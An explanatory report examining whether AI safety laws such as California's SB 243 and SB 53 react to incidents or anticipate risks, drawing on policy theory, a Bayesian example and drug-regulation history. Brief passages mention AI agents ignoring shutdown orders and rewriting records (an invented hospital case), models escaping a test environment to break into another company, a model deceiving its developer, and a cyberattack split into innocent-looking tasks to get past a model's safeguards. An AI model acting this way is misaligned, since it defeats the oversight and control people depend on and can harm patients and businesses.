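# Do AI safety rules follow the latest incident or anticipate future risks?

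## What the claim says and how it can be tested

AI safety rules are laws, regulations and company policies meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. A common complaint is that governments and AI developers write them in response to whichever harm was last in the news, and so fail to cover risks that have not yet appeared. California passed two AI laws in the autumn of 2025, and the complaint seems to fit only one of them.

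Senate Bill 243 regulates companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as friends, mentors or romantic partners. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, cited the suicide of a Florida teenager who had become attached to one as a reason to legislate, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing. Senate Bill 53 covers the developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest of them must publish their plans for avoiding catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. No AI model had caused such an incident. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) mentions no incident. The reasons it gives for the law are an expert report, the federal government's failure to act, and California's standing as a leader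 in AI.

Which of these two laws is typical? If most rules look like SB 243, does that leave people exposed to the kind of harm SB 53 is about?

### Basic terms

In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or a near miss in which it could have. Near misses are included because they can alarm lawmakers too. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses the word more narrowly. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) limits incidents to events that led to actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards". The harms it lists, as quoted by the website beSpacific, are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights and other legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

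Legislators sometimes define incidents even more narrowly. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and late amendments limited some categories to events that result in harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, although a model that deceives its developer can count without any injury.

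Harm that builds up gradually is hard to capture in any definition based on single events. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a state-linked attacker had split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks and given them to Anthropic's model Claude. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* argues that draft European guidelines would not clearly require anyone to report such an attack, because the harm came from the tasks combined.

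Salience is how much public and political attention a harm is getting at a given time. It does not always depend on how severe the harm is, or even on when it happened. The Florida boy died in February 2024, but the case became news only in October, with a wrongful-death lawsuit. That August, two researchers had warned in *MIT Technology Review* about addictive AI companions, and OpenAI had reported that some people testing GPT-4o used language suggesting an emotional bond with it. Both publications treated the harm as a future danger, though it may already have led to a death. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a June 2026 panel where the privacy strategist Simon MacDougall said that the biggest event is not always the one that drives new regulation. MacDougall put more weight on timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine.

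A threat model is a specific account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what result. An example is "a person with undergraduate biology training follows a chatbot's instructions to grow and release a known pathogen", whereas "AI might help terrorists" is too vague to be a threat model.

AI companies use threat models in their risk frameworks, which are published policies on which severe AI risks they test for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. A capability threshold is a level that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes such frameworks as typically a set of if-then commitments,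 in which the company takes specified measures if a model reaches a given threshold.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organization METR, identified twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which used capability thresholds. The most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI uses "High" thresholds for capabilities that worsen existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" thresholds for a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". As written, then, part of OpenAI's framework covers harm that has not happened before.

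### Three claims in one complaint

Some people who complain that AI rules are reactive mean that incidents determine when the rules are adopted, which is the timing claim. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* makes a version of this claim. It says that policymakers were largely unaware of the emerging risks of social media until crises, such as harm to mental health, provoked a reaction, and that the same may happen with AI.

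Others mean that incidents determine which harms rules cover. This is the content claim, and it need not be a criticism. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, calls the history of high-tech regulation "a path studded with incidents" and argues that each incident gave regulators information to base their rules on.

The neglect claim is that attention to recent incidents leaves future risks unaddressed. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) comes close to this claim in arguing that proposals such as the European Union's AI Act mainly target AI's immediate risks rather than its broader, longer-term ones. But a risk can be immediate without having been in the news recently. Lawmakers might focus on immediate risks because they or their voters understand them better.

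Any of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. Suppose a chatbot scandal gives a legislature the votes to pass a broad bill that has sat in committee for two years, and the bill also covers AI-designed pathogens. The scandal determined when the law passed but not what it contains, and it got a future risk covered sooner. Only the content claim is true of an agency that revises its rules every January, whatever the news, and fills each revision with harms from last year's complaints, while a sister agency handles future risks.

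The neglect claim can also be isolated, though less easily. A regulator might adopt rules on a fixed schedule and copy them from an old international standard, while its staff spend the year investigating chatbot deaths and never draft a planned rule on AI cyberattacks. Incidents would not have determined the date or content of the rules it adopted, but they would explain why the cyberattack rule is missing.

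A gap in coverage therefore doesn't establish the neglect claim, because something else may have caused it. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill on powerful models that preceded SB 53. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), he and several of California's members of Congress objected that nobody had yet observed the harms the bill was meant to prevent. They faced what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma, in which a rule made early may prove useless but waiting may allow serious harm. If a future risk goes uncovered for lack of observed harm, the cause is not that a recent incident drew attention away from it. The two problems do reinforce each other, though, because a standard of proof that only past harm can meet will favor rules about past harm.

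### What else might move lawmakers

Political scientists have a theory of why "focusing events", which are sudden and visible harms, should push an issue up the policy agenda. But several other things could also prompt AI safety rules, and two of them are easy to mistake for incidents because they also make the news.

A demonstration is a product release or test result that shows a new capability without causing harm. For example, in spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved able to find thousands of vulnerabilities in critical software. Bracy describes how governments took notice and President Trump soon signed an executive order on the cybersecurity of advanced AI. A warning is a forecast, expert report or insider's alarm about a harm that has not happened, such as the expert report behind SB 53.

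Existing legal powers also affect when regulators act and what they object to. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, within months of its release, using European privacy law that was already in force. The authority's objections concerned personal data because that was what the law covered.

Competition between governments can also encourage new rules. Newsom's office called SB 53 "first-in-the-nation" and presented it as a model for the country. But competition can equally hold rules back when a government fears they will slow its own companies.

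A legislature can also move quickly when it already has a proposal to work from, whether or not an incident prompts it to act. Very little in SB 53 was new. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that it turned AI companies' voluntary commitments into law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* traces it to the vetoed bill and the experts' recommendations, and notes that New York's RAISE Act likewise applies only to large developers of advanced models.

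### A scheme for coding rules

Testing each of the three claims requires the same four facts about every rule: when it was first proposed; which event its authors cite; whether that event was a harm, a demonstration or a warning; and whether the rule's text covers more than that event.

A rule should be dated by when its substance first appeared, because the date of the bill can be too early or too late. SB 53 dates from January 7, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, but Wiener added the duty to publish safety plans only in July. A committee had already held a hearing on similar duties in April 2024, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows.

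The cited event comes from the rule's preamble, its author's statements, committee papers or the announcement at signing. These sources give the stated reasons for a rule, which may differ from the actual ones. A senator may cite a vivid case to win support for a bill already drafted, and a government may prefer to sound farsighted. The EU has presented its AI regulation as anticipatory and future-proof, as *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) points out, but whether it is depends on the regulation's text.

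Most events are easy to sort into harms, demonstrations and warnings, though a single rule may rest on all three. The committee analysis of SB 53 cites deepfakes that people had already used to try to influence elections (a harm), an exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour (a demonstration), and a statement by several hundred experts that AI poses a risk of human extinction (a warning). Some events change category as they unfold. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 began as an internal test of OpenAI models, a would-be demonstration, and became an incident when the models got out of their test environment and broke into another company.

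A rule motivated by past harm from another technology is still anticipatory about AI, because AI did not cause that harm. For example, Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal as saying that Congress failed on social media and must act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real".

Judging a rule's reach means checking, clause by clause, which parts address a harm other than the one in the cited event. The result can change between drafts. The March 2025 draft of SB 243 would have required chatbot operators to stop rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique for making products habit-forming. This requirement went well beyond suicide. In July the bill still included a duty to curb such engagement-maximizing design, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). That duty is absent from the summary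 of the enacted law in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), which lists disclosure that the chatbot is artificial, protocols on suicide, protections for minors, annual reports and civil liability. The bill seems to have narrowed toward the incident as it moved through the legislature.

A rule is reactive if the kind of harm it targets had already occurred when the rule was first proposed, and anticipatory if it had not. This classification depends on how broadly the harm is described. SB 53 is reactive if the harm is "cyberattacks with help from AI", but anticipatory if it is "a cyberattack that an AI carries out without human oversight and that does a billion dollars of damage". Anyone who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by choosing the description. The best way to prevent this is to write down the threat model in the rule's own terms, including the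 actor, steps and result, before looking for past incidents that match.

### An invented rule

Suppose in October a nurses' union publishes a model bill on hospitals' use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. One clause requires staff to confirm any bulk change an agent makes to appointments, and another requires developers to test whether an agent obeys an order to shut down. The union cites a laboratory test in which an agent rewrote a whole simulated appointment book and ignored an order to stop, but no agent has yet harmed a patient.

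The following March, an agent at a real hospital cancels 300 cancer treatments overnight, and several patients get worse. In May, a senator introduces the union's text, cites the cancellations, and adds a clause requiring hospitals to telephone patients after any automated cancellation. The bill becomes law in September.

| Clause | First proposed | Event cited at that time | Type of event | Reaches beyond the cancellations? |
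|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff confirm bulk changes | October | Laboratory test | Demonstration | No |
| Developers test shutdown | October | Laboratory test | Demonstration | Yes, to agents that will not stop |
| Hospitals telephone patients | May | Cancelled treatments | Harm | No |

Two of the law's three clauses are anticipatory under the scheme, including the one that would have prevented the incident, though a newspaper would call it a law about the cancellations. The timing claim looks plausible, since nobody in the legislature had taken up the union's text before March. The content claim is poorly supported, because only the telephone call clause came from the incident. The law doesn't support the neglect claim, because its shutdown clause covers a harm that no patient has suffered. The incident might still have pushed some other bill off the calendar, but nobody could learn that from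 reading this law.

### What would count against the claim

The timing claim would be weakened if legislatures adopted AI rules about as quickly in quiet months as in the months after an incident, or if grave incidents regularly led to no new rule. The delay between a capability and a law is also relevant evidence, but it depends heavily on the starting date. By AGORA's dates, SB 243, which followed a death, took 256 days from introduction to signature, and SB 53, which did not, took 265. On this measure, the incident appears to have made little difference to speed. But measured from the April 2024 hearing on its predecessor, SB 53 took nearly eighteen months.

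If a large share of clauses cover more than the events their authors cite, or were written before any such event, that would be strong evidence against the content claim.

Testing the neglect claim also requires counting failed proposals, because a count of enacted laws would leave out SB 1047, and bills about unseen harms may fail more often. If such bills were no more likely to fail in the year after a major incident than in other years, the claim would be much weaker. Researchers also need a list of future risks to check whether the rules cover them. They could start with the threat models in company frameworks, though recent news may have shaped those too.

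A rule that appears soon after an incident and cites it in its preamble may still have had another cause. Incidents are now so common that almost any law will closely follow one. Wide use of a technology can also lead to both incidents and a wish to regulate, without either causing the other. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state committees on AI, found that policy discussion came after widespread deployment. We would expect much the same pattern whether or not any particular incident influenced the discussion.

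Better evidence comes from comparing drafts from before and after the event, from votes that changed, and from places that heard the same news and did nothing. New York enacted a chatbot law with similar provisions earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). The same death may have moved both states, or California's legislators may have had New York's text to work from. Padilla introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025, about three months after the Florida lawsuit became news. The lawsuit may have prompted the bill, but California's legislators also introduce most of their bills at that time of year.

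## Why rules might follow incidents

California's legislature had the power to regulate companion chatbots before the Florida lawsuit became news, and researchers had already warned about addictive AI companions. If the lawsuit did prompt SB 243, the question is why a death that has happened is more persuasive than one that experts predict. Political scientists have tried to explain this by how governments divide their attention, and psychologists by how people judge risk. Neither explanation shows whether reacting to incidents is a mistake, because that depends on how much an incident reveals about future harm.

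### Problems, solutions and political will

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how the US federal government decides which issues to take up. He argued in 1984 that the steps in the textbook account of policymaking can happen in any order, because they belong to three largely separate "streams" of activity. In that account, a politician identifies a problem, officials work out the options, and the politician picks the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains how each stream works.

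The problem stream consists of the issues competing for politicians' attention, and that attention can jump abruptly from one issue to another. In the policy stream, researchers, officials, congressional staff and interest groups develop proposals, often over years. They revise a proposal until it is workable, affordable and acceptable to their colleagues and the public, a process Kingdon called "softening". The politics stream covers elections, lobbying and the public mood, which affect whether politicians want to act. Major change becomes possible when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and politicians have a motive to adopt it, but most of these "windows of opportunity" close before anyone uses them.

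Attention usually fades before anyone can write a good law. Advocates therefore prepare their proposals in advance and, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". The nurses' union in the invented example had its bill ready five months before the hospital's agent cancelled any treatments.

The theory predicts that an incident will lead to a law only if a proposal and willing politicians are already in place. A change of government can open a window just as a disaster can. Cairney and Zahariadis add that a problem may hold policymakers' attention only when they know a solution exists, so a finished bill may be part of why politicians keep talking about an incident. Earlier warnings matter too, since Kingdon thought that even major events may not hold attention unless they reinforce a problem "already in the back of people's minds".

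Kingdon's theory predicts that a law will mostly contain what its advocates had ready. That could be much broader than the incident or barely related to it, because many proposals begin as answers to other problems. The theory therefore partly supports the timing claim but counts against the content claim. Still, an incident can affect which of several waiting proposals legislators pick up. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the theory is meant for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot might be seen as a failure of mental health care, product design or child protection, and each interpretation favors a different bill.

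The theory's popularity is weak evidence that it is true. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but they say few of the studies stay close to Kingdon's original concepts. They also ask whether anyone can define the concepts precisely enough to measure their effects. If researchers recognize a window only because a law passed, no case could disprove the theory. To test it fairly on AI, researchers would have to say that a window is open before they know whether a law will pass.

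### Sudden events and slow institutions

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. These focusing events draw attention to a problem, and citizens and policymakers often press for solutions afterward.

If AI incidents work in the same way, hearings and bills should cluster in the months after a bad one. They should tend to address the kind of harm that just occurred, though the event does not determine the remedy. Gradual harms are less likely to prompt this response. Emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, does not happen on a particular date, and journalists may not be able to report it as an event until there is a lawsuit or a death.

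Birkland tried to explain why some disasters change the political agenda, which implies that others do not. Tracing existing laws back to the disasters behind them will miss the disasters that produced no law. A disaster can also change the agenda without leading to a law. A month of hearings would confirm that an event had focused attention even if every resulting bill failed in committee.

Baumgartner and Jones wanted one theory to explain both the long periods when policy hardly changes and the moments when it changes dramatically. They called their theory punctuated equilibrium, after the theory in paleontology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. Their studies of American policy typically cover about 50 years.

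A government can seriously consider only a few issues at once, so specialized committees and agencies handle the others and mostly make small adjustments. Veto points and crowded calendars keep new issues off the agenda. When an issue finally reaches the agenda, many politicians turn to it together, and the change can be much larger than the latest event seems to justify. In *Punctuated equilibrium theory and foreign policy*, Joly and Richter trace both the usual blocking of new issues and the occasional disproportionate shifts to the same institutions.

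In a simple model, each year brings one new reason to change a country's AI law, and the legislature acts only once there are ten. It does nothing for nine years, then passes one large law in the tenth. Newspapers will credit that year's event, although it supplied only a tenth of the reasons.

If policymaking works like this, the timing claim can be true even if the content claim is false. Rules leave both past and future harms uncovered during the long wait before a burst of policymaking, whatever is in the news.

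There is some evidence that slow institutions cause policy to change in bursts. Jones and Baumgartner's *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, part of a set of essays on policy change, discusses the "friction" that institutions add between public priorities and government decisions. The essays rank sets of policy data by friction and report that it accounts for most of the pattern in what governments produce. This doesn't show that incidents set off the bursts, since an election or a court ruling could also do so.

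### Why memorable harms seem likely

Politicians and voters also have to judge which risks are serious, usually without good statistics. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable.

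In one experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names, read one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One group of listeners wrote down as many names as they could, and recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. A different group of 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

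The true difference was only one name, so this experiment doesn't show that availability causes large errors. A second experiment comes closer to showing that. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether several letters, including K, appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All the letters were more common in third place, but words are easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 people judged most of the letters to be more common in first place. The median estimate was that K comes first twice as often as third. In a typical text it comes third twice as often as first, so the estimated ratio was wrong by a factor of four. Paying people for accuracy in a version of the task made no difference.

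People often misjudge how common different causes of death are. The essay *Availability* on the website Read the Sequences describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, whose participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. News coverage is a plausible explanation, since murders get more of it than suicides do, but the comparison alone doesn't prove that coverage caused the error.

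The availability heuristic can also apply to future events, since Tversky and Kahneman argued that people overestimate the likelihood of events that are easy to imagine. A well-staged demonstration or a film about a rogue AI could make a future harm seem likely, while a dull but common failure goes unnoticed. The heuristic therefore predicts rules about vivid harms, many of which will be recent incidents.

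Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how one person's misjudgment of a risk can spread until legislators feel pressure to act on it. Someone expresses alarm about a risk, usually after a striking event. Other people, who know little about the risk, take the alarm as evidence and repeat it, so the next person hears it from more sources and finds it more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people go along with the alarm to win approval or avoid criticism. For example, a senator might doubt that chatbots cause many suicides but keep quiet for fear of seeming callous toward a grieving family. An availability cascade combines both. Each round of discussion makes the risk easier to bring to mind, so people think it more likely and discuss it more.

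Kuran and Sunstein call people who start cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs" and find them on all sides of politics. Environmental groups publicized the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear accidents to win tighter regulation, and advocates for corporations publicized unusually large damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. The article's main examples of costly errors include the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. But Kuran and Sunstein also credit such campaigns with overcoming public apathy about long-neglected problems, and they do not treat every law that follows a public outcry as a mistake.

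Their remedies include expert review of regulations, a public database of scientific findings about risks, and more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands. These would slow the response to a false alarm, but might also delay the response to a real one. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, challenged Sunstein's later work on public fear from a cultural perspective. If people's values shape which risks they fear, better statistics alone may not lead them to agree.

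The precautionary principle tells governments to guard against possible harms before there is proof. In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) objects that every precaution creates risks of its own, so nobody can be cautious about everything. Governments therefore have to choose which risks to guard against, and Sunstein argues that they often choose the ones that come to mind most easily. By this argument, the salience of a risk can shape anticipatory rules as much as reactive ones.

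### Waiting for complaints

Legislators might prioritize visible harms even if they judged every risk correctly. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress look for problems themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for people to complain.

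Waiting for complaints takes a committee less work because other people find the problems. Suppose a committee oversees 50 programs, of which two go wrong each year. If it inspects them all, it does 50 inspections to find two problems, and voters may care about neither. If it waits, it does only two investigations, and the people who complained have already done much of the work. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, adds that a complaint shows members that the problem matters to their constituents, who will give them credit for fixing it. He cites research finding that Congress uses this kind of oversight more than any other. But Congress also does a lot of oversight that no complaint prompted, so these incentives don't fully explain its behavior.

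McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about misbehavior by agencies, but the same incentives apply to new technologies. A committee can hear testimony from a bereaved parent but not from the victims of a future AI-assisted epidemic, and if a law prevented the epidemic, few voters would know whom to thank. This theory supports the neglect claim more than the others do, because it predicts that legislators will leave future risks uncovered even when they know about them.

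However, people can also complain before any harm occurs. McCubbins points out that US agencies must generally announce the issues they are considering and invite comments, which lets critics alert Congress before a decision takes effect. Biologists could likewise complain that an agency is ignoring AI-designed pathogens, but they would have no victim to bring to the hearing.

### How much to learn from one incident

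The reasons above explain why governments might react to incidents, but whether they should depends on how much an incident ought to change their estimate of the risk.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how often AI agents will cause major power cuts in a region. The simplest assumption is that these power cuts follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently at a constant average rate, λ per year. The analyst describes their uncertainty about λ with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over all positive rates. Its density is proportional to λ^(*a*−1) × e^(−*b*λ), and its mean is *a*/*b*. In effect, the analyst starts out as if they had already seen *a* power cuts in *b* years.

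The analyst then observes k power cuts in t years, which has a probability proportional to λ^k × e^(−λt). Using Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies this by the starting distribution, or prior, to get λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with mean (a + k)/(b + t). The analyst has added the new power cuts to the old ones and the new years to the old years.

Two hypothetical analysts start with the same estimate of 0.1 power cuts per year. One has a weak prior, equivalent to having seen one power cut in 10 years. The other has a strong prior, equivalent to having seen 20 power cuts in 200 years, perhaps from records of many similar regions. Each power cut costs $1 billion, and a safeguard that costs $60 million a year would prevent half of them.

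| | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, per year | 1/10 = 0.100 | 20/200 = 0.100 |
| Estimate after a year with one power cut | 2/11 = 0.182 | 21/201 = 0.104 |
| Estimate after a year with none | 1/11 = 0.091 | 20/201 = 0.0995 |
| Yearly benefit of the safeguard at the start | $50 million | $50 million |
| Yearly benefit after one power cut | $91 million | $52 million |

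At the start, neither analyst should recommend the safeguard. After one power cut, the analyst with the weak prior should recommend it, but the other still should not. The same law passed after the same incident would therefore be sensible learning given the weak prior and an overreaction given the strong one. One incident multiplies the estimate by roughly 1 + 1/a, so the less experience people have of a type of harm, the more the first case should change their estimate. The hundredth case of a familiar fraud should change it almost not at all, however much coverage it gets. Many AI harms have little precedent, so a strong response to the first example of one may be reasonable.

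In the same example, a cascade would inflate the estimate. If people with the weak prior hear about one power cut from five sources and count it as five, their estimate becomes 6/11, or 0.55 per year, which is three times what the evidence supports.

Forgetting an incident too quickly is also an error. If ten years pass after the power cut without another incident, the weak-prior estimate falls to 2/21, or 0.095, about where it began. A government that loses interest after six months does so long before the evidence justifies it.

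If the causes are independent, the power cut should not change estimates of other risks, such as someone using AI to make a dangerous pathogen. But risks can also share a cause. Suppose the analyst thinks there is an even chance that AI developers are careless, and that carelessness doubles the rate of both kinds of event. The pathogen rate is 0.05 per year with careful developers and 0.10 with careless ones, for an average of 0.075. A power cut is twice as likely if developers are careless, so seeing one raises the probability of carelessness from one half to two thirds. This raises the estimated pathogen rate to 0.083, an increase of about 11 percent, so the incident gives no reason to think less about pathogens.

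Some money should still move from them to the grid safeguard if the budget is fixed and that safeguard has become the better use of the next dollar. The neglect claim therefore needs evidence that attention moved further than the change in risk could justify, not just that it shifted after an incident.

Some sudden responses correct an old failure rather than overreact to a new event. If the safeguard had cost $40 million a year, it would have been worth buying before any power cut. A legislature that bought it only afterward would be correcting its earlier failure to do so, even if the event hardly changed anyone's estimate of the risk. Kuran and Sunstein see this benefit in campaigns that overcome apathy.

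The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful for AI. As models become more capable and more people use them, λ may rise, and years of safe operation with older models are weaker evidence that newer ones are safe. This is a reason for a weaker prior and a larger response to each new incident.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for an incident gives regulators more information, but the technology spreads in the meantime. David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

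Leverage declines partly for technical reasons, because people build other things on top of a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to a political reason as well, which is that groups form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. By the time a harm is well understood, those groups may be strong enough to block effective controls.

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* treats the Collingridge dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law. But faster lawmaking mainly helps legislatures act before a technology becomes hard to change. Even a legislature that could pass a bill overnight would still not know, early on, which harms to address.

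The power-cut example shows how the dilemma can trap even a careful regulator. With the weak prior, the safeguard is at first worth $50 million a year and costs $60 million, so the regulator waits. A power cut then raises its value to $91 million. By then, grid operators have built their systems around AI agents, and adding the safeguard costs $120 million a year, so the regulator declines again. Both decisions are correct given the evidence and costs at the time, but the region never gets the safeguard.

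Collingridge favored choices that are easy to correct later. Suppose a rule requiring operators to leave room for the safeguard would cost $5 million now and keep the safeguard's later cost at $60 million a year. On the weak prior, there is about a 9 percent chance of at least one power cut in the next year. If one happened, the safeguard would be worth at least $31 million a year more than it cost, or about $309 million over ten years. Nine percent of that is about $28 million, well above the $5 million outlay. The regulator can therefore justify this small rule before any incident, even though the full safeguard is not yet worth its price. This calculation assumes that the region can recover from the first power cut and use what it learned. It does not apply to a harm so severe that recovery is impossible, because evidence from the first case would come too late.

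## How safety rules arose for drugs, nuclear power, aviation and oil

Writers on regulation often tell its history as a series of disasters, each followed by a law. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article on American oil law, lists three such pairs. The discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State, led to the Superfund clean-up law. The gas leak at Bhopal, India, led to a US law on chemical emergencies and the public's right to know about them. The wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez led to the Oil Pollution Act. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes explaining laws this way as common among scholars.

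Lists like this one fit the timing claim, but they can't test the content claim because they leave out what legislators were already considering when the disaster happened.

### Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it around the country. More than 100 people died in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

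The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search and, with help from local officials and doctors, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could seize the product only because the label was wrong. The word "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, which it didn't, and the FDA would have had no case if Massengill had called it a "solution" instead.

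President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after doctors first reported the deaths. Manufacturers now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The act also covered cosmetics and medical devices, which had nothing to do with the poisonings.

A bill to replace the old drug law had been in Congress since 1933. USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* describes it as deadlocked until the scandal, but Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. He says supporters spent those five years trying to stop Congress from removing the parts they thought essential. The deaths clearly sped up the bill, but if Cavers is right, they may have brought the law forward by only a year or two.

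This case supports the content claim better than the timing claim. Ballentine says that Congress added the section on new drugs to prevent another such tragedy, and *Part II* of the FDA's own history also says that the outcry reshaped the drug provisions.

But the new section required evidence of safety for every new drug, when Congress could have simply banned diethylene glycol from medicines. The law therefore also covered harmful drugs that nobody had yet tried to sell, and 22 years later it kept one of them off the American market.

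### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver started investigating drug companies in 1959 because their prices were high. FDA historian John Swann says in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the hearings changed direction when a former company executive criticized misleading advertisements, then added that, even worse, some of the products didn't work.

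Kefauver's 1961 bill, S. 1552, dealt with both problems. It would have required evidence that drugs were effective and would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors after three years for a fixed fee of 8 percent (Wilkening, 2019, *The price of pills*). The industry and the American Medical Association fought the bill, and the White House did not support it.

Meanwhile, a German company had been selling thalidomide as a sedative since 1956, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, typically missing or stunted limbs. In September 1960, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey received the application to sell it in the United States. She refused to approve it because the evidence was more testimonials than clinical data, and she later asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy.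 The 1938 act gave her the authority to insist on evidence of safety.

Two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, independently traced the birth defects to thalidomide in late 1961. Helen Taussig, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Congress about the link the next year. A few newspaper reports appeared, but the story faded. In July 1962, with the bill struggling, Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page.

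According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Americans also learned that the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for supposed trials. Seventeen affected babies were born in the country, about ten of them to mothers who got the drug through these trials. On August 3, President Kennedy sent the Senate Judiciary Committee amendments to strengthen S. 1552 (*Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 1962). Both houses passed the bill unanimously on October 2, and Kennedy signed it eight days later.

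The bill therefore came before the scandal, and its main new demand, proof that a drug works, did not address what had gone wrong. Thalidomide was a good sedative. Glauberman (1997), in *The Real Thalidomide Baby*, points out that the problem was safety in pregnancy, which the 1938 act already covered in theory.

However, other parts of the law did respond to thalidomide. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* says that the agency drafted provisions specifically to prevent a similar disaster. The law gave the FDA more control over trials and required patients' informed consent. It also stopped drugs from going on sale automatically if the FDA failed to act within 60 days. The law no longer included Kefauver's provisions on patents and prices.

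The case is good evidence for the timing claim, since a failing bill won unanimous support in about three months. Time's *New Drug Law* (1962), published the week after the signing, credited national shock over thalidomide rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation. But the harm had been public in Germany for more than half a year before Kefauver, whose bill had stalled, made it salient in the United States in July. He was an availability entrepreneur in Kuran and Sunstein's sense, and his bill helped cause the scandal that led to its passage.

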